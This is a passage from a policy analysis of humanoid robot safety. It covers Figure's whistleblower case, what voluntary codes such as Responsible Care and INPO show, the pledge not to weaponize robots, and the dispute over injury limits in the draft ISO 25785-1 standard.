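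If a court found that Figure had weakened the plan as alleged, it would show that even investors, who usually know far more about a company than its customers do, can pay for safety work that doesn't happen. A company can promise to spend on safety, then cut that spending once it has the money. Investors could protect themselves by releasing funds only as the company meets agreed safety targets, but customers who buy a few robots have much less bargaining power.

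Even a complete victory for Gruendel would not show that Figure's robots are more dangerous than its rivals'. Any humanoid strong enough for warehouse work may be able to break a bone, and the risk depends on how often it moves fast enough to do so near people and what stops it. Comparing makers would require putting their robots through the same tests. Gruendel could also win without proving every technical point, because California law protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation, even if they are wrong.

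Buyers would learn just as little from a victory for Figure, because a company can have good grounds for dismissing someone who is right about a hazard. If the two sides settle, they may keep the evidence confidential, and the public would learn nothing more about the robot. A trial could make test results public, but long after customers had to decide whether to buy.

The promised quarterly reports would have been more useful to buyers, though Figure would still have chosen what to put in them. Car buyers don't have to rely on the carmaker's account, because a rating body can buy a car and crash it. An independent tester could test a humanoid in much the same way, but the results might not stay valid as long. A humanoid can get a new balancing controller overnight, whereas a car keeps the frame it was tested with, so the tester would have to repeat the tests after every major update.

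## Shared reputation and voluntary industry codes

When the press reported Gruendel's claim that Figure's humanoids could fracture a skull, potential buyers might have decided that all humanoids were too dangerous, or they might have decided that only Figure's were and ordered from a rival. The case for sharing safety practices depends on the first reaction being stronger, so that one lab's accident reduces the others' sales. If the second is stronger, labs gain from each other's accidents and have little selfish reason to help prevent them.

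### Blame for everyone or customers for rivals

Both reactions can happen at once, and the balance depends partly on who had the accident. Suppose makers sell 10,000 humanoids a year, of which the company that has the accident sells 3,000 and a rival sells 2,000. If the accident puts off a tenth of every maker's customers, the rival loses 200 sales. If 700 of the remaining customers of the company that had the accident also switch to other makers, in proportion to those makers' sales, the rival gains 200 and its total sales don't change.

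Suppose the accident happens at a maker that sells only 300 robots. Even if all 270 of its remaining customers switched, the rival would gain about 56 sales but still lose 200 of its own. An accident at a small company therefore hurts its competitors more than one at a large company, because they have fewer customers to win.

*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites several studies in which one company's recall or accident hurt others in its industry. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1% on average. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. Electricity companies' shares fell after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, although most of the companies had nothing to do with the plant.

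### Chemical companies after Bhopal

Barnett and King studied whether this kind of harm changes over time. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Five years later, the main US chemical trade association adopted Responsible Care, a *voluntary code*, meaning rules of conduct that an industry body sets for its members. Barnett and King compared how ordinary chemical accidents affected other companies before Bhopal, between Bhopal and the code, and after the code.

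They searched newspapers from 1980 to 2000 and kept 92 accidents that had killed or injured someone and didn't coincide with other big company news. They left out Bhopal itself because it was so extreme. For each accident they looked at the shares of the other companies in a sample of 735 with chemical operations, and calculated

abnormal return = *R* − (*a* + *b* × *M*)

*R* is the share's return on a given day and *M* is the return of the whole stock market. The numbers *a* and *b* describe how the share had moved with the market over roughly the previous year. If a share that normally matches the market falls 0.5% on a day when the market rises 0.5%, its abnormal return is −1%. Barnett and King added up these returns over the days following each accident.

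Before Bhopal, an average accident took about 0.3% off the share prices of other companies in the same branch of the industry. Between Bhopal and the code, it took off about 1.1%, and after the code the loss was negligible. The companies that had the accidents lost about 1% on average over the whole period, so in the late 1980s a chemical company could lose roughly as much from a competitor's accident as from its own.

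The figure for the years before Bhopal is the weakest, because only about 4% of the observations come from that period. The fall after 1989 is better supported. Barnett and King checked whether investors had forgotten Bhopal, and found that the time since the disaster explained little. They also found that before the code, an accident at a member of the trade association had cost other companies about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member, but the code more than cancelled that difference.

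The code reduced the damage that a member's accidents did to other companies, but it didn't shield the member from other companies' accidents. Non-members therefore gained as much as members did. A company could benefit without joining, which created the usual temptation to free ride.

Under the code, companies gave thousands of plant tours, worked with local officials and helped each other in emergencies, while the association spent millions on advertising. Investors may have worried less because the plants had become safer or because the industry had become better at reassuring people, and share prices can't show which.

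Humanoid robot makers have not yet had a disaster like the Bhopal gas leak. If they resemble chemical companies, a rival's accident may do them little harm now but much more after the first such disaster, and labs that judge the risk by their experience so far will underestimate it.

### Cruise's accident and Waymo's growth

Self-driving taxis offer a more recent test. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car braked but hit her too. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

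Cruise told reporters and officials about the other driver and the braking, but was much less open about the dragging. Three weeks later California suspended its driverless permits, saying that the cars endangered the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide. Its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. It later admitted giving federal investigators a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

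Its main rival, Waymo, kept its permits and grew, giving more than 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024 and 150,000 by that October. The public did not become noticeably more afraid, either. In surveys by the American Automobile Association, 68% of US drivers said in early 2023 that they were afraid of self-driving vehicles, and 66% said so a year later. The big rise, from 55% to 68%, came before the accident.

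Customers seem to have moved from Cruise to Waymo, although nobody knows how fast Waymo would have grown if Cruise had stayed in business. Several things helped people tell the two companies apart. Each needed its own permit, so California could punish one without stopping the other. Waymo had published its mileage. Cruise's worst trouble came from its lack of candour, for which nobody could blame Waymo.

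Few of these things are true of humanoids. US makers don't need a permit that a state could withdraw, none publishes its fleet's hours, and a visitor knocked over in a theme park may not know who made the robot. A humanoid accident is therefore more likely than Cruise's to damage the whole industry. But the Cruise case shows that a company can protect itself by making its record easy to distinguish from its rivals', which is a reason to publish safety data even if nobody else does.

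Waymo could also learn from Cruise's accident, because Cruise eventually published an outside investigation. Pulling over is normally the safe thing to do after a crash, but not when a person is under the car. A humanoid that takes an extra step to keep its balance might make the same mistake with someone lying at its feet.

### Who joined Responsible Care

Shared reputation gives companies a reason to set up a code, but the code may not change what they do. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, has had more statistical scrutiny than most. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The trade association responded with ten principles and more than 100 management practices, and required every member to adopt them.

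The practices covered what companies should organise but set no targets for results. One called for "ongoing reduction" of waste, for example, but each company chose the amount and could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of the study the association had not expelled anyone for failing to follow the code.

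King and Lenox studied about 1,500 companies with 3,606 plants, using data from 1987 to 1996 on the toxic emissions that US plants must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. A plant that emitted more than this counted as relatively dirty. They then averaged the scores of each company's plants.

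The companies that joined tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, so they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also tended to pollute more than others in the same line of business. These heavier polluters may have joined because they had the most to learn, or because membership made them look like everyone else, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen".

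After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. When the researchers allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but they still found no sign that members improved faster. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise great progress while improving more slowly than non-members.

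### More pollution and fewer accidents

King and Lenox's comparison could still mislead if companies joined because they expected cleaning up to be unusually hard. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this in a study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They looked for factors that influenced a company's decision to join but would not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. For instance, if local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the code becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure doesn't directly affect Dow's plant in Louisiana. Researchers can then estimate how membership affects the Louisiana plant.

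Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the code. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across all the plants, so the difference equals roughly four years' progress. The exact size of the effect is uncertain. In an earlier draft with fewer plants, they found no average effect on pollution per employee in most of their calculations and an increase of 7–9% in some. Neither version supports the idea that the code reduced pollution.

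The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a very different result for accidents. Their presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* covers 2,963 plants and 304 accidents that each killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had more accidents, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12 for non-members, but members also ran riskier plants. After correcting for this and for the decision to join, the researchers estimated that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the code and 1.32 with it, a reduction of 69%.

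The estimate depends heavily on that correction, which implies that without the code, members would have had almost four times as many accidents per plant as non-members actually had. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the code instead gives a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The larger estimate also just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the effect on fatal accidents was too uncertain to count as a finding. The code probably prevented some accidents, but the 69% figure is much less certain.

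Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point to costs to explain why the same code was associated with fewer accidents but more pollution. The code worked best where it drew companies' attention to something already in their interest. An accident brings lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can often prevent one by paying attention, training people and correcting faults. Workers want to avoid accidents too. Cutting pollution usually means buying equipment or redesigning the process, and many of the chemicals were unregulated, so companies paid little for releasing them.

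Membership may also have reduced outside pressure on companies. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members had fewer planned government inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. This could help explain the pollution result, since a company that expects fewer inspections has less reason to spend money on reducing emissions.

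A code for robot makers would probably follow the same pattern. Makers already want to prevent falls, which damage expensive robots and injure customers' staff. A code that required chief executives to sign a yearly report on falls might help. It would do less to prevent harms that makers and their customers don't bear themselves, such as a robot in a shop startling or recording elderly visitors.

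### What outside audits added

Critics of Responsible Care had long complained that nobody checked whether members followed it. In 1992 campaigners asked 192 plants run by members nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996 and made independent audits compulsory from 2005.

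Economists tested the audits by comparing the change in accident rates at members' plants with the change at other plants over the same years. Suppose members' accidents fell from 1.5 to 1.0 per 100 plants after the audits began, while non-members' fell from 1.2 to 0.8. The economists would attribute only 0.1 of the members' 0.5 drop to the audits, because non-members' accidents also fell by 0.4, so something else had evidently made the whole industry safer.

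*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) applied this method to 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected, but the audits had no obvious effect on either outcome.

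By then they may have had little left to add. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues found that from 1995 to 2010 members no longer had significantly fewer accidents than non-members. The early gains may have faded, or the rest of the industry may have caught up, helped by the process safety rules that the US government introduced for everyone in 1992. The audits also checked a company's management system, and a company can have the right procedures without having fewer accidents.

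Audits of robot makers could fail in the same way. An auditor learns much less from confirming that a lab has a procedure for investigating falls than from counting the falls.

### How nuclear operators inspect each other

The US nuclear industry's scheme has a much better reputation. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. Operators misread the situation from their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators made a similar mistake at low power but recovered. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had urged it to warn customers, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

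Before the end of the year, the electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founding chairman, quoted by Barnett and King, explained why, saying, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." The companies were also financially exposed to each other's accidents. Under US law, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must help pay. Today each could owe more than $150 million per reactor.

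INPO collects fault reports from every plant, works out which faults matter elsewhere, and tells the other plants what to do about them. About every two years, it also inspects each plant with a team of around 20 people, including experienced staff from other companies, who spend two weeks watching how people work. The team looks at the control room, maintenance, training and the handling of earlier faults, and INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

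INPO doesn't publish these ratings, but it presents them at a yearly meeting of chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant has to sit among colleagues who know its rating. Poor ratings also cost money. The companies insure their plants through a mutual insurer they jointly own, which requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

Confidentiality makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes. Managers find it harder to ignore those mistakes because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine an operator or shut a reactor. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

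The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how slowly peer pressure can work. INPO had criticised its management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have needed the shutdown to be effective.

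US reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. In 1980 a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year because something had gone wrong. By the 2000s this happened less than once a year, and reactors' output had risen from under 60% of capacity to about 90%. No US reactor has had another core meltdown. Rees, who wrote the best-known study of INPO, considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

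It is hard to prove that INPO deserves the credit. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, a problem Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note for codes in concentrated industries generally. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners had their own reasons to keep reactors running. INPO doesn't catch everything. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. So the statistical evidence for INPO's effect is weaker than that for Responsible Care's failure to cut pollution. But unlike the chemical code, INPO had inspectors who watched what people did, and consequences for plants that performed badly.

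### The pledge not to arm robots

In October 2022 six robotics organisations published a code of their own, an open letter promising not to turn their robots into weapons. They were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, the Swiss company ANYbotics, Canada's Clearpath Robotics, China's Unitree and Open Robotics, which develops widely used robot software. According to Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022), the six had spent part of the past year discussing the problem together.

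Shared reputation was one of the stated motives. A few people had attached guns to robots they had bought and posted the results online, and a video of one company's armed robot could frighten customers of all six companies. In their letter, the companies warned that armed robots would damage public trust in the technology. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) quotes Boston Dynamics' chief executive, Robert Playter, making the same point.

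The signatories promised not to arm their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots", or the software that makes them work, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk. The companies include an exemption in the full text, in ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, saying they are "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

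Engadget's *Boston Dynamics and other industry heavyweights pledge not to build war robots* calls the letter non-binding. The letter doesn't define a weapon, appoint anyone to monitor the signatories or hear complaints, or set a penalty. Some of its promises would also be hard to keep. For example, Open Robotics gives away its best-known software, so it can't review the plans of everyone who downloads it.

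Boston Dynamics has gone further than the letter required. Its terms of sale forbid customers to arm its robots, and it supported a Massachusetts bill to restrict armed robots. Unitree's record is less consistent with the letter. *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) reports that Chinese state television has shown an armed Unitree robot accompanying troops on an exercise. *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that an armed version of another Unitree robot, the AS2-W, appeared in joint military drills in Mongolia weeks before the company unveiled it.

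Neither report shows that Unitree fitted the weapons or knew of the plan. The company has said it doesn't sell to China's military, and an army could buy its robots through a dealer. But Unitree also promised to look into its customers' intentions where it could, and no outside body can check whether it did, whereas INPO sends inspectors to its members' nuclear plants.

In October 2026 Unitree advertised a "bodyguard" version of its full-sized humanoid, the H2. *Unitree Unveils Fearsome Bodyguard Robot* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which the robot punches a dent in a car door and scares off an actor holding a knife. The robot carries no weapon, so Unitree may have kept to the wording of the pledge. Yet the letter began from the worry that people might use robots to "threaten, harm, or intimidate others", and a 70-kilogram machine that can dent a car can do that without a gun.

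The video also raises ordinary safety concerns. When the robot dives to save a child-sized dummy from a slow-moving car, it sends the dummy flying onto the pavement. Landymore mentions earlier videos of Unitree's smaller G1 kicking a child in the chest and a man in the nose. The pledge doesn't cover unsafe movements like these because it concerns deliberate weaponization.

Companies that never signed the letter are even freer. Of the five companies that ship the most humanoids, only Unitree was an original signatory. Ghost Robotics, an American maker of robot dogs, displayed one carrying a rifle the year before the letter. Shane (2024), in *Chinese military’s rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress*, reports that US lawmakers wanted their own military to study the threat from armed Chinese robot dogs. At a robot fair in Beijing in August 2026, a state aircraft company showed a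 humanoid it is developing to load missiles onto planes. Feng (2026), in *Chinese firms showcase robots’ potential in aviation, security and military applications*, adds that the uses on display included restraining suspects.

A voluntary code is especially hard to keep when it covers weapons. The nuclear code works partly because a government backs it, but governments are among the most likely buyers of armed robots. Robot makers might still keep a code about falls or emergency stops, which no large customer wants them to break, even though the pledge failed to restrain the industry. The pledge also shows that outsiders can't tell who is keeping a public promise if there are no inspections.

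### Which of INPO's advantages robot makers have

King and Lenox attribute INPO's success to the small number of companies, the limited competition between them and the regulator in the background. Inspections, insurance and shared liability probably helped too. Makers of humanoid robots have very little of this.

| What helped INPO | Nuclear operators | Humanoid makers |
|---|---|---|
| Few members | A few dozen companies at the start | Five companies shipped 85% of humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, but many small ones also sell them |
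| Little direct competition | Most had a regional monopoly | They compete for the same buyers and investors |
| Shared losses | All help to pay for one company's accident | No formal arrangement, and no major accident yet to test the effect on reputation |
| Work that inspectors can watch | A fixed plant with a permanent staff | Robots scattered among customers, with software that can change overnight |
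| Insurance tied to ratings | A joint insurer requires membership | No equivalent |
| A regulator that can stop operations | The NRC licenses every reactor | US makers need no licence to sell a humanoid |

The lack of competition may matter less than it appears. Around 2000, many US reactors passed to companies that sold electricity on open markets. The economist Catherine Hausman, in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), found no sign that their safety got worse. But those companies still had little to fear from helping each other, since a safer reactor in Ohio doesn't take customers from one in Illinois. Robotics labs may have more to fear, because a safer humanoid might take customers from a rival's.

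Robot makers can't create a regulator, but they or their customers could meet some of the other conditions. A warehouse operator that buys from several makers could require each one to let a joint team watch its emergency-stop tests and read its fall records. An insurer could charge more to cover robots whose makers refused. It would be better for inspectors to visit the maker's test floor than thousands of customers.

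A bigger obstacle is that a scheme among American labs would leave out the five largest makers, all of them Chinese, and an accident with one of their robots could still hurt the American labs' reputation. Small makers pose a similar problem, because they have the fewest customers to lose and the least money for inspections.

Timing may be the hardest condition to meet. The nuclear companies founded INPO within nine months of Three Mile Island, while the chemical companies took five years after Bhopal to act together. Executives in both industries already knew about the hazards, but it took a disaster to convince them that a competitor's mistakes could hurt their own companies.

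## Common safety standards and the dispute over how strict to make them

Engineers from Agility, Boston Dynamics and other companies are already drafting an international safety standard for robots that have to balance. People who want labs to compete on safety expect such committees to settle for what the least willing member accepts, or to write rules that suit only today's machines. Supporters of sharing think good procedures can prevent both. The way the committee works and a dispute over how many injuries to allow provide some evidence on who is right.

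### How a committee writes a safety standard

A working group of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, is drafting ISO 25785-1, a consensus standard for dynamically stable (balancing) robots at industrial sites. MTA, a British manufacturers' association, circulated the original proposal in 2025. According to the proposal, existing rules weren't enough because ISO's standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, its standard for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of moving around, and its standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

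Companies supply much of the expertise. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025) names three leaders of the US delegation: Kevin Reese of Agility, the project leader; Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics; and Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), the main US robotics trade association. Suppliers and consultants take part too. Novanta, a robot component maker, describes the work in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. The working group meets for several days at a time to argue over wording, and smaller groups redraft disputed passages between meetings. Outsiders can comment through their national standards body.

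The working group writes a first draft of the standard and sends it to the countries on ISO's robotics committee. After revisions, all of ISO's member countries can comment and vote, and a final vote comes before publication. Companies don't vote at these later stages, because each country has a single vote. A draft passes if at least two thirds of the votes from the committee's participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 24 participating countries vote, six can oppose the draft without stopping it.

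A maker that dislikes a limit therefore can't veto it, but it has more influence earlier, when the working group decides by consensus. ISO defines consensus as the absence of sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned. Unanimity isn't required, but a large robot maker could reasonably claim to be an important part of those interests.

By June 2026, ISO had a committee draft out for consultation. Novanta says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which puts publication around mid-2028. Similar projects have run late. In November 2017, the US committee on industrial mobile robots had nearly finished drafting the first part of its standard and planned to publish two parts together in early 2019, according to A3's *Robot Safety Standards Development for Mobile Robots*. It announced the first part in February 2021, and the second followed in 2023.

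Humanoid robots may start working without safety fences before the standard is ready. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expected in October that they would do so within 18 months, or by about April 2028. The lack of a standard hasn't held back sales either. Oitzman (2025) surveyed the unfinished standards in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* and concluded that companies couldn't deploy humanoids in volume until 2027 at the earliest, but makers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026.

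### Where the standard would not apply

ISO 25785-1 covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it does not apply to humanoids in shops, theme parks or homes. Fewer than one in five humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to manufacturing and warehousing. Even a strict standard would therefore leave out most of the robots now being sold, unless many research sites count as industrial.

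The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. Some makers plan to have a person remotely steer their home robots through difficult tasks. A robot that usually steers itself but sometimes gets this help wouldn't fall under the exclusion, though the standard still wouldn't cover it in a home. In Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*, Aaron Prather of ASTM International describes remotely operated humanoids in homes as "new territory".

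Other documents may fill part of the gap. ISO is close to replacing its 2014 standard for service robots, and BSI's *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026) is a draft safety standard for household robots. But such standards can require little of walking robots. The 2014 standard, for example, requires makers to minimise the risk of overturning or falling, and refers them to stability tests for wheelchairs.

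### One severe injury per million hours

In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that roboticists were divided over how strict the industrial rules should be. According to *Humanoid Robots Get Kill Switches*, a summary of the article in the FutureParty newsletter, the argument took place at quarterly meetings held by A3, which represents more than 1,400 companies. Some participants wanted to put safety above everything else, while others worried that heavy-handed rules would stifle innovation.

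A translated repost of the article adds two details that are less certain than the rift itself. A draft reportedly limited severe injuries from falls to fewer than one per million operating hours. Gruendel, then Figure's head of product safety, reportedly suggested a more lenient rival standard. It is unclear whether he was speaking for Figure, which had publicly supported safety standards earlier that year.

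The suggestion is surprising, because Gruendel alleges in his lawsuit that Figure fired him after he pressed for stricter safety measures. He may have been presenting his employer's view. Or he may have wanted Figure to be more careful but still thought the limit unworkable, because robots could not yet meet it or makers could not yet prove that they did.

The limit would allow a fair number of injuries, even though it sounds strict. If 10,000 robots each ran for 4,000 hours a year, for a total of 40 million hours, they could cause almost 40 severe injuries a year without exceeding the limit. For each robot, that is an average of about one severe injury every 250 years.

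For comparison, the most important safety functions on industrial robot arms generally have to reach a reliability grade called Performance Level d. *What are performance levels?*, a guide from the sensor maker SICK, explains that this means one dangerous failure per 1 million to 10 million hours. A dangerous failure would stop the safety function from working when needed. For example, a gate switch might no longer cut the power, which hurts someone only if a person opens the gate before anyone notices the fault. If one in ten dangerous failures caused a severe injury, an arm that only just reached the grade would cause one severe injury per 10 million hours through failures of that function. The reported limit for falls would allow ten times that rate.

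Meeting it could still be much harder, because a humanoid can fall even when none of its parts has failed. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, Prather and Keller (2025) argue that failures per hour are a poor measure of this danger. An engineer can use data on a switch's parts to calculate how often it will fail. But whether a robot keeps its balance depends on what it is doing, what the floor is like and whether someone bumps into it, so its chance of falling in an hour is very different on stairs than on a flat floor.

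A simple formula separates the things that matter:

severe injuries per hour = *f* × *p* × *q*

Here *f* is the number of falls per hour, *p* is the chance that someone is within reach when the robot falls, and *q* is the chance that the fall severely injures that person. Suppose a robot falls once every 1,000 hours, someone is within reach 5% of the time, and one in ten of those falls causes a severe injury. The robot then causes five severe injuries per million hours, which is five times the limit. If the warehouse rearranges its aisles so that someone is within reach only 0.5% of the time, the rate drops to 0.5 per million hours and the same robot meets the limit.

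The maker controls *f* and can reduce *q* with padding or a softer way of falling, but *p* depends mostly on the customer. ISO's first document sets requirements for the robot, and a separate one on how to install and use it is still to come. A maker could fairly object to a limit that it might exceed because of a customer's floor plan. The committee could instead base the limit on standard assumptions about the workplace, or set separate limits for the robot and the site.

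The committee would also have to decide which hours count. If a robot spends half its time standing on a charger, where it can't fall, counting those hours would halve its injury rate without making it any safer. Counting only the hours a robot spends walking or carrying would prevent this, but makers would need to agree on what counts as walking.

### Whether strict rules keep newcomers out

Opponents of strict standards suspect that established companies want them to burden newcomers. Meeting a standard does cost more per robot for companies that sell fewer robots. If it costs $5 million to prove that a robot meets a standard, a company selling 3,000 robots adds about $1,700 to the cost of each, while one selling 300 adds about $16,700. An established company might therefore accept a rule that raised its own costs if it raised its small competitors' costs more.

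A limit on injuries per hour makes this worse if makers have to prove compliance from their robots' records. A lab with 100 robots would need seven and a half years to log the necessary 3 million hours without a severe injury, whereas Agibot could do it in less than three months. The newcomer could fail even if its robots were safer, because it had sold too few.

Companies on the committee have other advantages. Novanta tells its customers that taking part gives "early visibility into emerging market expectations and regulatory direction". A start-up that can't spare an engineer for several days of meetings has to wait for the published text, and by then its design may be hard to change. A company might also hold a patent on something the standard requires. ISO asks participants to disclose such patents, and leaves out the patented feature if the owner refuses to license it on reasonable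 terms.

It is less clear that established companies are trying to keep newcomers out of this market. Agility and Boston Dynamics help to lead the US work, and a strict standard could force every company to spend on safety computers as Agility has. But neither company is among the five largest makers. Figure, whose head of safety reportedly wanted the more lenient rule, was valued at $39 billion that autumn and could easily afford a $5 million test programme. Small companies have more to fear, and there are many of them. Prather and Keller counted over 120 companies developing humanoids in 2025.

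Standards bodies have ways to reduce the burden of compliance. Novanta says the working group is trying to define safe outcomes and let each manufacturer decide how to achieve them, which stops a large company from writing its own design into the rules. The documents are a minor expense, with the US industrial robot standard starting at $655, according to The Robot Report. But neither the flexible rules nor the low price of the documents does much to reduce the cost of proving that a robot meets the standard.

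A lab could show sooner that its robots meet a more lenient limit. If the limit were ten severe injuries per million hours, the lab would need only 300,000 hours without a severe injury, which 100 robots would accumulate in nine months. This is the best argument for leniency, because a limit that nobody can check for seven years does little to protect workers in the meantime. But under the more lenient limit, 10,000 robots each running 4,000 hours a year could cause 400 severe injuries a year instead of 40.

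One compromise would be to tighten the limit as a maker's fleet grows. At ten severe injuries per million hours of operation, a lab with 100 robots could cause up to four a year while it gathered evidence, but it would have to meet the stricter limit before selling thousands of robots. This would let new makers enter the market without allowing hundreds of injuries, though each maker would have to report its hours and injuries honestly.

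### Whether committees weaken rules to keep members

People who want labs to compete on safety worry instead that the committee will be too lenient. A company can ignore a voluntary standard, so the committee has reason to offer terms that most companies will accept. A company can also take its case to another standards body. If Gruendel did propose a rival standard, the possibility of one could have pressured the committee to relax its own.

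A committee that cares only about safety might accept a weaker rule too. Suppose a strict rule would prevent 80% of severe injuries from robots that met it, but makers of only a third of the robots would follow it. It would prevent about 27% of all severe injuries, assuming the robots were equally dangerous without the rule. A weaker rule that prevented half of the injuries and that every maker followed would do nearly twice as much good. The comparison changes if a law, insurer or large customer makes companies follow the strict rule.

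Existing robot standards suggest that committees write vague rules where they lack a good way to measure safety. Prather and Keller's report gives many examples. The US standard for industrial mobile robots requires the robot to stay stable while travelling, but covers only tipping caused by a load that is too heavy or too far from the base. The US standard for driverless industrial trucks makes the user responsible for keeping the load stable, and requires a check only when the user thinks one is necessary. Companies that sell trucks can easily agree to this rule because it leaves the work to their customers.

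Committees have been stricter where measurement is well established. ISO's industrial robot standard sets a numerical reliability requirement for the main safety functions of robot arms. The 2025 revision of the US version clarified those requirements and added guidance on cybersecurity, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025), so it didn't become less demanding. Companies can more easily accept a numerical requirement if they know how to meet it and can see that their competitors must meet it too.

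Safety standards for balancing robots are still vague. Prather and Keller's report found no standard method for testing a humanoid's balance, and its chapter on people and robots lists the acceptable rate of malfunctions as an open question. The committee's most likely failure may therefore be a strict-sounding rule that nobody can check, rather than one that openly allows too many injuries. A limit per million hours could be impossible to check if makers were free to estimate their own rates.

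### Whether standards freeze early designs

Robot standards change slowly. ISO published its main industrial robot standard in 2011 and replaced it in 2025. The US version went 13 years without a revision. The US standard for industrial mobile robots dates from 2020, and ANSI, the American standards institute, reports that the 2026 edition makes no technical changes. Humanoids went from laboratory machines to mass production in those six years, while the standard's text on stability stayed the same.

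Committees can publish supplements in the meantime. A presentation by A3 (2022) lists six US technical reports on industrial robots from 2014 to 2019, on subjects such as safeguarding and risk assessment. One adopted ISO's 2016 guidance on collaborative arms, which the 2025 US revision then added to the main standard.

Universal Robots began selling such arms in 2008, eight years before ISO published the guidance and 17 years before it became part of the main US standard. The slow standards process may have made some customers hesitate, and the company had to persuade them with certificates of its own, but it didn't stop the company from selling a new design. An outdated standard seems more likely to leave a new machine without suitable rules than to keep it off the market.

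The danger of freezing a design is greatest when a rule prescribes a mechanism, as the emergency-stop rules for robot arms do. Prather and Keller point out a less obvious example, the common requirement that a stop must not create any new hazard. A humanoid may have to take an extra step or swing its arms to stop without falling, and either movement could hit someone, so the rule, read literally, would forbid the safest available stop.

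A standard that limits the injury rate lets makers choose how to meet it, whether with two legs, four legs or an airbag. But confirming an injury rate takes millions of hours of operation, whereas an inspector can check a switch in an afternoon. The more freedom a standard gives designers, the harder it is to check in advance whether they have met it. Committees can partly avoid this problem by prescribing a test, such as recovering from a push of a certain strength, and leaving the design open.

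### The IEEE, American and Chinese programmes

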